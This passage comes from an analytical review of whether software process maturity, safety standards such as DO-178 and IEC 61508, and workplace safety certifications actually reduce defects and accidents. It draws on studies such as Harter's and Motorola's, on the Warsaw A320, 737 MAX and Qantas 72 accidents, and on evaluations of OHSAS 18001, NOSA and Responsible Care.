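| Development | Low complexity | 61.33% | 60.19% |
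| Development | Clear requirements | 64.00% | 46.62% |
| Development | Ambiguous requirements | 63.21% | 58.98% |
| Production | Clear requirements | 77.84% | 23.63% |
| Production | Ambiguous requirements | 82.01% | 28.92% |

In development, a higher CMM level made a difference mainly on large or complex projects, where many people have to coordinate their work. Small and simple projects gained almost nothing, and projects with ambiguous requirements gained little. Harter and colleagues suggest that a disciplined process does little for a team that doesn't know what the software should do. If so, stricter process would be least useful against faults in the requirements, which have caused some of the best-known aviation accidents. But the production defects don't fit this explanation. The share of them that were severe fell by more than 50 percentage points whether the requirements were clear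 or ambiguous, with no significant difference between the two.

The study has several strengths. Outside assessors determined the CMM levels, and the customer and the developer checked each other's records of defect severity. The second check mattered because the contract required the developer to fix severe production defects quickly, which gave it a reason to call them minor. All the projects used the same programming language, and none reused old code. Harter and colleagues also checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, and none of these had a significant effect.

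The main difficulty is that Harter and colleagues measured the share of detected defects that were severe. Suppose a large project at CMM level 1 has 69 severe defects and 31 minor ones, so 69% are severe. If the same project at level 5 still had 69 severe defects but its more diligent staff recorded 88 minor ones, the severe share would fall to 44% with no improvement in safety or reliability. The study relies on earlier research for the claim that total defects fall as CMM levels rise.

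One of those earlier studies, Harter and Slaughter's own *Process Maturity and Software Quality* (2000), analysed about 33 products that an information technology company had developed over 12 years. Products made at higher CMM levels had higher measured quality in development, in the customer's acceptance tests and in production, although the evidence was weakest for production. The description of the company closely matches the one in the later study. It may well be the same company, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

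Harter and colleagues report that after nine years of an improvement programme, Hewlett-Packard had cut its defects per line of code by a factor of six, but its critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5. The two figures may not be comparable, because the second might be a simple count rather than a rate per line. If they are, the share of defects that were severe rose at Hewlett-Packard, the reverse of Harter and colleagues' own finding.

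The development result also depends heavily on the statistical model. Before any adjustment, the correlation between CMM level and severity among development defects was −0.009, practically zero. Adjusting makes sense because the company took on more complex projects as its CMM level rose, which could have hidden a benefit. But the result then depends on the model handling complexity correctly. The production result depends less on the model, since its unadjusted correlation was −0.15, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

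Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. The company's CMM level mostly rose over the years, but its tools and its knowledge of the customer's business presumably improved too. The level dropped from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year but recovered the next year, so the drop provides little evidence for separating the effect of the level from the effect of time. The software was also an inventory system, whose severe defects stopped people from doing their jobs rather than injuring them.

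### Motorola's projects

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared projects at different CMM levels within Motorola's government electronics division, where about 350 engineers worked on software. To normalise the defect counts, it converted each program's size into an equivalent number of lines of assembly code. Nine projects at level 2 had 890 defects per million such lines, compared with 411 for five projects at level 3, 205 for eight at level 4 and 126 for nine at level 5. The rate fell by a factor of about two with each level, and at level 5 it was about a seventh of the level 2 rate.

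Unlike the share of defects that are severe, these figures do show fewer recorded defects. But Motorola counted a mistake as a defect only if it wasn't caught in the phase of work where it was made. A coding mistake that a reviewer caught during coding didn't count. The rates therefore depend on how early the teams caught their mistakes as well as how many they made, and they don't show how many reached the customer.

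The projects also graded themselves every quarter, and most were unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for the unfinished projects by counting only the completed portion of each one. That adjustment works only if teams find defects at a steady rate. If they find most defects in final testing, they will have found fewer than half when a project is half finished. Motorola was helping new projects start at level 5, so its level 5 projects may have been younger on average, which would make their defect rates look too low.

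Motorola was also running other quality programmes, and Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that higher CMM levels did not account for all of the gains. Eight years later, Ladkin wrote that "no reliable correlation has ever been demonstrated" between following a process model and the quality of the product. This was fair, since Motorola's results had shown a correlation but not a reliable one. The production data from Harter and colleagues are stronger evidence against his claim, though they come from a single company.

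### From CMM levels to SILs

Applying this evidence to safety standards assumes that a higher SIL demands something like a more mature process. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick tried to work out the connection in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (2001), using ISO/IEC 15504. This standard for assessing software processes grades each process from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (continuously improving). A company might have a level 3 process for design and a level 1 process for documentation.

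They compared the texts of the two standards, without any data on defects, and concluded that a developer needs at least a level 2 development process for SIL 1 or SIL 2. IEC 61508 requires plans, reviews and controlled documents even at SIL 1, and nobody can produce these properly without managing the work. They proposed process levels 3 and 4 for SIL 3 and SIL 4, but described these as postulates, based on the argument that nearly defect-free software requires a well-defined process and statistical quality control.

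Benediktsson and colleagues had data from trials of ISO/IEC 15504, in which assessors had graded hundreds of processes at real organisations. Among engineering processes, 36% of those used for highly safety-critical software were at level 3 or above, compared with 19% of the rest, but the first group contained only 31 processes. Across processes of every kind, the highly critical projects had a slightly larger share at the two lowest levels, 67% against 62%.

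Next, they matched the trials' four grades of safety criticality to the four SILs and compared each process with the level they had proposed for it. In the projects matched to SIL 3 and SIL 4, about 42% of the processes fell short by two levels or more. The matching was rough, and the proposed levels may have been too strict. But some organisations that wrote software that lives depended on evidently had quite undisciplined processes in the late 1990s. If an assessor certified such an organisation's software at a high level, that level would reflect the standard's requirements much more than the organisation's actual practice.

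The results from German, Motorola, and Harter and colleagues can all be right, because German studied smaller differences in process than the others did. Moving up several CMM levels changes almost everything about how an organisation works, including its planning, training, reviews and use of data. It is reasonable to believe that changes on that scale leave fewer serious defects, at least in large projects. German compared teams that already worked in similar ways and differed mainly in one expensive testing requirement and in how independently they checked the work. A regulator who demands level A instead of level B is relying on this smaller kind of difference, and the published evidence gives little reason to expect it to reduce defects much. Nobody seems to have published even a comparison like German's for SILs.

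### Whether to save strong methods for high levels

Thomas concluded that if a method reduces defects, developers should use it at every level. Recommending stronger methods only at higher levels assumes that they prevent more failures but cost too much to use everywhere, and Thomas doubted both assumptions. There was little evidence that many of the recommended methods reduced failures, and the ones that did reduce defects also saved money, because avoiding a mistake is cheaper than finding and correcting it later.

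Motorola's figures give this some support. Diaz and Sligo estimated that on a typical 100,000-line project, moving from CMM level 2 to level 5 would save about $611,000 in corrections for an investment of about $90,000. They assumed that each defect takes 16 hours to fix, and their estimate is open to the same doubts as their defect rates. Ganssle (2012), in *The Cost of Quality*, describes another paper by Benediktsson, which calculated that an organisation with very mature processes could build SIL 3 software with no more effort than an ordinary organisation spends on software that isn't safety-critical. This result came from a formula for estimating project costs, not from measured projects.

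Some strong methods still take too much labor to use everywhere. According to German, analysts who formally verified code against a mathematical specification got through about five lines a day in 2003. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take one person about 20,000 working days. It therefore makes sense for developers to reserve this work for code whose failure would do the most harm. Static analysis of a military aircraft's safety-critical code, by contrast, cost less than 0.4% of the aircraft's development budget on average, even when analysts did it after the code was finished.

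In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly propose allocating effort differently. A claim on which lives directly depend would need at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as tests and static analysis, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to undermine the other. Less critical claims would need only one kind. This fits German's results better than adding another layer of testing does, because German found that static analysis catches flaws that even very thorough tests miss. But Weaver and colleagues had not yet validated their approach either.

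Companies could learn much more about this from records that many of them already keep. A developer of safety-critical systems gave Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) access to two projects and to data from many earlier ones. They treated each phase of development as a barrier that removes some faults while people introduce others, and used the records to estimate how many faults remained at release. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case formula can convert that estimate into an upper limit on the failure rate. If a company kept such records for its SIL 1 and SIL 3 projects, it could check whether the stricter process had left fewer faults in programs of similar size.

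## Whether accidents come from the faults that the standards address

Records like these could show whether a stricter process leaves fewer faults in the code. But removing those faults prevents accidents only if the faults would have caused them. Daniels, drawing on Ladkin's compendium of computer-related incidents with commercial aircraft, traced most avionics incidents to unsafe requirements rather than faults in the code.

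### The landing at Warsaw

One of Daniels's examples is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, Ladkin's page at the University of Bielefeld, describes a landing that seemed normal, though somewhat fast. For nine seconds after touchdown, the pilots couldn't get any of the braking systems to work. Then the spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and reverse thrust deployed, and the wheel brakes took effect four seconds later. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers almost 700 metres in nine seconds. The A320 ran off the end of the runway, crossed an earth bank and burned. The first officer and one passenger died.

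Spoilers and reverse thrust can be dangerous in the air, so the A320's designers had the computers block them until the aircraft was on the ground. The requirements required weight on both main landing gear legs, although fast-spinning wheels could also release the spoilers. The pilots had banked slightly to allow for a crosswind, so one leg touched down several seconds before the other, and the wheels were slow to spin up on the wet runway. The computers therefore blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust, as the requirements specified for an aircraft in flight.

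DO-178 offers little protection against this kind of accident. A reviewer would have found that the code matched its requirements, and tests derived from those requirements would have passed. The mistake was easy to make because a looser rule might have let the spoilers deploy in the air. Someone had to anticipate a fast landing on one leg on a wet runway to avoid it.

The compendium is good evidence that such accidents happen, but poor evidence of how common they are. The University of Bielefeld says the compendium relies heavily on discussions in the RISKS Forum, an online digest about computer failures. The forum's readers probably took more interest in a puzzling accident like the one at Warsaw than in a routine fault that a pilot dealt with quickly. The count also depends on how one classifies the cases. Ladkin warned that the compendium's categories overlap, and noted that some people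 would treat a bad specification as a failure of the system and others as a failure in its development.

### Thirty-four control-system incidents

HSE made a similar count for industrial control systems. Its *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis from the 1995 first edition, which assigns each incident to the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives each phase's share of the 34 incidents. The last column below shows the number of incidents calculated from each share.

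| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Mistakes in design and implementation, the phase that includes writing the code, were the primary cause of only about five of the 34 incidents.

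These shares are rough. HSE wanted to raise awareness of the technical causes of failure, and used cases in which "obvious defects could have been prevented". An inspector choosing cases for that purpose might well prefer a plain gap in a specification to an obscure coding fault. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the true share for specification could be from about 29% to 61%.

Picking one primary cause also takes judgement. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, imagines a driver who is late for a meeting, skids on oil in a new sports car and hits a road sign. One could blame the driver's speed, the lorry that leaked the oil or the position of the sign. Similarly, if a specification omits a hazard, a designer fails to notice the omission and nobody tests for the hazard, an analyst could attribute the accident to specification, design or testing.

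IEC 61508 covers all five phases in the table, whereas DO-178 leaves the hazard analysis to others. If anything, HSE's figures support the broader scope of IEC 61508. But most of the software methods that become stricter as the SIL rises concern design, coding and testing, the phase in which HSE placed about one incident in seven.

People can still make mistakes in a phase that a standard covers. Operations Engineer's *Safety first* draws on HSE's analysis of 100 serious incidents and concludes that IEC 61508 is not enough. In one case, a maintenance engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was only pausing between steps of its automatic cycle. The engineer would have been in danger even if the control system had worked perfectly. In another, a machine restarted with an engineer inside because the gate's interlock had failed, the sort of failure that a SIL is supposed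 to make rare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are better documented than most accidents involving software. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the MAX's engines led Boeing to add a function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

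Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, examined the first crash, of Lion Air flight 610, in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). MCAS took its readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The KNKT found that the left sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right one. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain kept control by moving the stabiliser back each time with an electric switch. After the captain handed over, the first officer didn't move it back far enough, and the aircraft dived.

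**Hazard assessment.** Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major". A Major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "Hazardous" one up to once in ten million. The KNKT found that, because of the lower rating, Boeing didn't have to give MCAS a second sensor. Boeing could also skip two detailed methods for tracing how component failures lead to accidents, according to KNKT findings quoted by AirInsight. AirlineRatings reports that investigators noted Boeing didn't test MCAS's full movement, or repeated activations, in a flight simulator.

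The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill, and at once move the stabiliser back to relieve the force on the controls. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move only

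0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The FAA asked a panel from NASA, its own staff and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it had found no studies supporting those response times. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer ones, even for events that the pilots expected. The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the remedy, switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. MCAS activated 12 times before they found it.

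MCAS could initially move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. After flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after this change but didn't update the stabiliser's safety assessment.

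The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that several false activations were no worse than one because pilots would correct each one. Its engineers also didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used it. Thomas warns against relying in this way on a good record from a different environment.

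Boeing told the KNKT that the stall warning on 737s had activated 25 times in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about once per ten million hours, far below the limit for a Major failure, so on paper one sensor was good enough. But a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one or two such events annually, and any of them might destroy an aircraft if ordinary crews couldn't cope.

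In more extreme flight conditions, Boeing did rate the failure as Hazardous. But its calculation assumed the aircraft would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time, so MCAS itself could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the target of one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this wasn't the standard industry approach.

DO-178 calls for checking a program against its requirements. For MCAS, this means confirming that it moved the stabiliser by the specified amount when the selected sensor gave a high reading. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Both were features of the design, so a higher software level would have led to more thorough tests of the same dangerous behaviour.

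Hazard assessment falls under a companion standard, ARP4754A, which covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. Boeing had chosen to meet the standard's objectives, and the FAA had agreed to Boeing's process, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found "numerous instances" in which that process fell short. Boeing recorded its assumptions separately from its requirements, with no obvious way to recheck them when the design changed. The hazard assessments seemed to describe a design that engineers had already settled, when they should have helped to shape it. The responsible FAA office received information about MCAS in fragments and had only 45 people, compared with about 1,500 in the Boeing organisation that certified work on the FAA's behalf.

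These are failures in how Boeing and the FAA applied the standard, and a defender can fairly say that they don't discredit its text. But the assumptions about pilots were standard across the industry, and the KNKT found that Boeing had followed accepted procedures for safety assessment. Even if Boeing had conformed fully and carefully repeated the analysis for the new limit, it could have used the same four seconds, found the same movement of about one degree, and reached the same rating. The panel thought that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which supports the idea that certification works partly by letting assessors insist on changes. Its chair, Christopher Hart, warned that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

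### Qantas flight 72

Redundant sensors would have helped the 737 MAX, but they don't protect against every bad requirement. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched down twice. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) reports that almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt hit the ceiling. Eleven passengers and a crew member were seriously injured, and another 39 people needed hospital treatment.

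The A330's flight control computers compared angle-of-attack data from three sources. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one unit had begun to send short bursts of false readings. The computers filtered out a single burst by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another burst arrived just as that period ended, they could accept the false reading and push the nose down.

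This accident is a harder case for defenders of the standards than the 737 MAX, because no neglected document or missing sensor explains it. The designers had expected false data and specified a defence against it, but the defence failed when the false data followed one particular timing pattern. A better hazard analysis might have found that pattern, but only if someone had imagined a unit failing in that way. Flight Safety Australia counts the accident among several incidents that prompted changes to training, software and hardware.

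### The defenders' reply

Defenders of DO-178 can answer that it was never meant to prevent accidents like these, because it leaves the hazard analysis to companion standards such as ARP4754A. Graydon and Holloway say the work is divided this way partly so that programmers don't have to be safety experts. On this view, the hazard analysis failed in the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents, and the software standard worked as intended.

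This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it limits what a regulator can conclude from conformance to DO-178. An aircraft's safety depends on how well the standards work together, so Graydon and Holloway suggest studying combinations of standards. They also cite some evidence that defects in requirements are a bigger problem than defects in the code. If so, much of an aircraft's safety depends on the companion standard.

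Some hazards may also fall into gaps between standards. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, note that functional safety standards cover failures and some foreseeable misuse but generally not deliberate attack. They analysed remotely driven vehicles for an underground mine, first under a machinery safety standard and then with sabotage and intentional misuse included. In the second analysis, they quite easily found hazards that they had missed in the first. A manufacturer could therefore follow the safety standard and be certified without anyone having considered those hazards.

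Defenders also reply that coding faults may cause so few accidents because the standards work. If coding faults caused 100 incidents in an industry and bad requirements caused 50, a standard that prevented nine-tenths of the coding incidents would leave 10. Requirements would then account for 50 of the remaining 60 incidents, or 83%. Critics would take that share as evidence that the standard addresses the wrong problem, even though it had prevented 90 incidents.

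But the same 83% could arise even if a standard did nothing. In a different industry, coding faults might always have caused 10 incidents for every 50 that began in requirements, perhaps because backup systems make most coding faults harmless. We therefore can't tell from the share of incidents that begin in requirements whether aviation's standard helped.

In HSE's analysis of incidents, published in 1995, design and implementation accounted for only 15% of primary causes. The first edition of IEC 61508 came three years later, so the share in that sample was low before the standard existed, which counts a little against the defenders. This is weak evidence about aircraft, however, because industrial control systems differ from avionics and some of those in HSE's sample may have contained little software.

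However, the static analysis of military aircraft software found potentially dangerous faults in finished DO-178B code, so programmers evidently do make mistakes that are worth catching with reviews and tests. Nobody has published how many dangerous faults the reviews and tests had already removed, or how many of those faults would have caused an accident.

### Telling success from irrelevance

Researchers would learn more from incidents per flight hour than from shares of incidents, especially if they counted coding and requirements incidents separately. If DO-178 works as defenders say, coding incidents should be much rarer in software developed under it than in similar software developed without it, while requirements incidents should be about equally common. Better pilots and backup systems wouldn't easily explain this pattern, though unusually careful programmers could.

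Detecting a large effect wouldn't take many incidents. In the imaginary industry above, the standard raises the share of incidents that come from requirements from 33% to 83%. By the usual approximation, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting that change with about 15 incidents from each group. Daniels's earlier list contains 15. The comparison still needs a matching set from similar software developed without the standard, and both sets would have to be complete enough that they didn't just reflect which incidents people found interesting.

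Development records could help sooner. Engineers could judge what each fault that a review or test caught would have done in flight. If many of the faults would have sent a wrong command to the control surfaces, the process is probably preventing accidents. If nearly all would have caused a misspelt message or a harmless restart, the low number of coding incidents has some other explanation. The engineers shouldn't know which method caught each fault, because they might favour the methods they believe in.

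Testing the companion standards would take a different experiment. Researchers could give several teams the design of a real system that later caused an accident, as it stood when engineers could still have changed it. Some teams would follow ARP4754A and others would analyse the hazards in their own way. Researchers would then compare the proportion of teams in each group that found the hazard. Engineers already know about MCAS, so the experiment would have to use obscure incidents, and records of these are mostly in companies' private files.

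## Whether certification makes organisations safer or only marks the safer ones

Even if someone showed that certified companies write safer software, certification might not be the cause, because safer companies might be the ones that choose to be certified (a selection effect). To separate the two explanations, researchers need records from before and after certification, and from similar organisations that never became certified. Nobody seems to have assembled both for a software safety standard, but researchers have for workplace safety.

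The best-known standard in that field was OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. It became the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. A company that adopted OHSAS 18001 had to identify hazards, assess the risks, put controls in place and keep measuring whether they worked. An independent auditor checked that it had done so. Like IEC 61508, the standard mostly prescribed activities.

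Workplace safety is easier to study than software safety. OHSAS 18001 covers how a company runs a site, whereas a software standard covers how it develops one product. Falls, cuts and burns are common, and a manager who sees one can often fix the cause within days, but a software fault may stay hidden for years. Many companies never adopted OHSAS 18001, so researchers have a comparison group, which they lack for airliner software.

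### OHSAS 18001 in the United States

The strongest evidence that certification itself helps comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They combined confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data on individual workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

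Viswanathan and colleagues found that the sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. They also estimated that certification reduced the number of cases by a further 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%. They used two methods to separate the effect of certification from the pre-existing difference between sites.

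The first method is matching, which compares certified sites with similar uncertified ones. Suppose that large factories have 30 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and small workshops have 60, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of certified sites are large but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the average rate is 36 at certified sites and 54 at uncertified ones. Certified sites look a third safer even though certification has no effect. The difference disappears when a researcher compares certified factories with uncertified factories of similar size, and does the same for workshops.

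Sites differ in many ways, so it is hard to find pairs that are alike in all of them. Propensity score matching reduces the differences to one number, each site's chance of becoming certified, which a statistical model estimates from characteristics such as size and industry. The researcher then pairs a certified site that had, say, a 30% chance with an uncertified site that had the same chance.

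The second method, difference-in-differences, deals with differences that remain after matching. Suppose that two groups of similar sites have these injury rates per 1,000 workers:

| Group | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | 80 | 56 | −24 |
| Matched uncertified sites | 100 | 90 | −10 |

After certification, the certified sites have 34 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than the uncertified sites. They already had 20 fewer before certification, and that part of the gap is the selection effect. The uncertified sites also improved by 10, perhaps because of better machinery across the industry. If the certified sites had improved by the same amount without certification, their rate would have fallen from 80 to 70. It fell to 56, so the estimated effect of certification is 14 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers, or 20%.

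This calculation assumes that, without certification, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose a factory's owners hire a new manager who replaces dangerous machines and also applies for a certificate. If the new machines alone prevented those 14 injuries, researchers using this method would still attribute a 20% reduction to the certificate. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but that check won't reveal a change that began at the same time as certification.

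Certification could also change how injuries are reported. Employers supply the injury figures, and a company that wants to keep its certificate may record fewer injuries. It could also improve its record by bringing injured workers back on light duties so that they don't miss any days. If certified sites had done this more often, we would expect cases of restricted duty to have risen, but they fell by 24%. This is some evidence against that practice, but it doesn't rule out sites leaving injuries off the record altogether.

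The study is good evidence that certification can prevent ordinary injuries, but it isn't conclusive, because companies chose for themselves whether to be certified. BSI, which sells certification, goes too far when it says the research could "conclusively prove" that the standard works. The estimate also applies only to companies that wanted a certificate. If a regulator made the standard compulsory, less willing companies would have to join, and they might do only enough to pass the audit.

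### Other studies of OHSAS 18001

In *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved after certification in 211 US-listed manufacturers, along with sales, productivity and profits. Companies may want certification mainly for their reputation, and Lo and colleagues note that companies such as Apple and Cisco had begun to ask their suppliers for it. But if a certificate only reassured customers, a supplier's sales should rise while its injury record stayed the same. The improvement in safety therefore counts against the view that certification is only for show, although a well-run company might have improved in all four ways anyway.

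*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reports a less favourable result from a survey of 1,898 certified and 3,249 uncertified Spanish firms. The certified firms had about 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at the others. They also had fewer serious accidents, but neither difference was statistically significant before adjusting for industry and size. After adjustment, certification was associated with slightly fewer minor accidents.

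The average rate of fatal accidents, however, was higher at certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at uncertified ones. This gap is less alarming than it looks because the figures average each firm's own rate, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such deaths would be enough to produce the average for the certified firms. Most of the gap also came from one group of industries, made up of mining and some kinds of manufacturing.

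The selection effect in Spain ran in the opposite direction from the one in the United States. About 45% of the construction firms were certified, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education, where accidents are much rarer. Across 51 industries, those with more minor and serious accidents tended to have more certified firms. The two findings are compatible if dangerous industries have more reason to seek certification, but the safer sites within each industry obtain it. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could therefore make the standard look either better or worse than it is. The Spanish survey also has no record of the firms' accident rates before certification, so it can't show whether they improved.

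Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury*, used yearly records from three certified and three uncertified Iranian companies from 1999 to 2009. They found no overall effect of certification. The average rate at one certified company fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 employees to 4.9, while the rates at the other two certified companies barely changed.

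The company that improved was certified in 2002, but its injury rate was already falling, from 20.3 per 100 employees in 1999 to 18.5 in 2000 and 15.9 in 2001. Anyone simply comparing the rates before and after certification would attribute to it some improvement that had begun earlier.

This study is too small to be strong evidence against the standard. Its 998 injuries came from only six companies, and one new manager or one dangerous machine could change a company's rate for years. The calculation used earlier for aircraft fleets would require only about 630 injuries to detect a reduction of one-fifth, but it assumes that events are independent. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that departments had not reported every injury to the safety office, and that some might have deliberately withheld reports after certification.

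### South Africa's safety stars

Some schemes grade companies instead of passing or failing them, much as IEC 61508 grades safety functions. In South Africa, the National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) awarded companies one to five stars. Its auditors scored about 300 items, many of them very specific, such as a rule that a stack of goods could be no taller than three times the shortest side of its base. Hedlund (2014) examined whether companies with more stars had fewer serious injuries.

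Earlier research was limited. Robson and colleagues reviewed studies of compulsory and voluntary safety management systems in 2007 and found only one of acceptable quality that related changes in audit scores to changes in health and safety outcomes. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to recommend voluntary systems or advise against them.

Hedlund sent questionnaires to 399 manufacturing companies and received 234 usable replies covering 1997 to 1999. He counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb, because companies can more easily leave minor injuries unreported. The table gives yearly rates per 10,000 workers. The "Noscar" was a special award open only to the best five-star companies.

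| Group | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Noscar | 0 | 2.43 |

At the national rates, these companies would have had about 419 permanently disabling injuries and 38 deaths. They reported 107 such injuries and 29 deaths. The difference in injuries is far too large to be chance, but the difference in deaths could be. Hedlund concluded that the stars were a "sound although imperfect" predictor of injury rates, and thought it plausible that NOSA's programme had prevented some injuries.

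Part of the link between stars and injuries was built into the scheme. A company could receive five stars only if it had at most one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. A disabling incident usually meant an injury that made a worker miss at least one shift. Suppose two equally dangerous factories have 100 workers each, and by luck one has a single incident in a year and the other has three. The first can still get five stars, but the second can get no more than three. Factories with more stars would then have fewer injuries even if the audit results were unrelated to safety. A SIL certificate avoids this problem because the assessor awards it without any record of failures, but the assessor therefore has less information.

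Companies could also choose when to be audited. NOSA's auditors generally looked only at the previous 365 days, so a company that had a fatal accident could skip an audit and come back later with a clean record. Hedlund observed one case in which a safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse. About a third of the companies lacked a full three-year audit history. To limit the resulting bias, Hedlund carried some ratings over to years without an audit.

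Even companies that kept to the schedule could mislead auditors. Most respondents (72%) disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor. Those who thought they could tended to take safety less seriously but had not received significantly fewer stars, which fits their claim that they could deceive the auditors. Fusani and Lami saw something similar in software companies, where engineers sometimes wrote documents late just to show inspectors.

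Hedlund doubted that only safe businesses had joined, because the respondents included foundries and explosives makers. But even within a dangerous industry, the best-run companies may have joined while the worst stayed away. The study has no records from before the companies joined and no matched group that never joined, so it can't separate NOSA's effect from the kind of company that NOSA attracted.

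### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The American chemical industry provides a rare chance to study what outside auditors add to a process standard. Its main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. The association required all its members to follow the programme's codes of practice on safety and pollution, but didn't require independent certification for the first 17 years.

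Some members seem to have taken the programme lightly. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that in 1992 a campaign group asked 192 facilities nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association added reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but the reviewers didn't audit compliance. From 2005, it required certification by an independent body, renewed every three years.

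If outside audits are what make such a programme work, we would expect a small effect on accidents before 2005 and a larger one afterwards. Published studies suggest the reverse. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before the audits began. By their main estimate, participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. These were serious accidents, with at least one death or three people in hospital, as they explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

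To deal with selection, they used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its accidents. Suppose 60% of firms under heavy pressure join, compared with 20% of other firms, and the first group has 3.2 accidents per 100 plants while the second has 4. The pressure has raised membership by 40 percentage points and lowered accidents by 0.8 per 100 plants. If it lowered accidents only by getting firms to join, joining prevents 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 accidents per 100 plants.

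The assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects accidents only through Responsible Care membership is weak, because a plant that installs better valves to satisfy a regulator may also have fewer fires, whether or not it joins. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used matching instead, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

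Another of their results suggests that the larger estimates are rough. They estimated that the programme reduced process accidents and accidents involving breaches of its codes by 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86%. This implies about 6.7 such accidents per 100 plants without the programme. Their main estimate, a 69% reduction, implies only 4.3 per 100 plants, even though it covers accidents of all kinds. The evidence still favours some benefit, but 69% is probably too high.

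Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) examined the audits themselves in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They used difference-in-differences on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, comparing Responsible Care plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. They found no statistically significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were.

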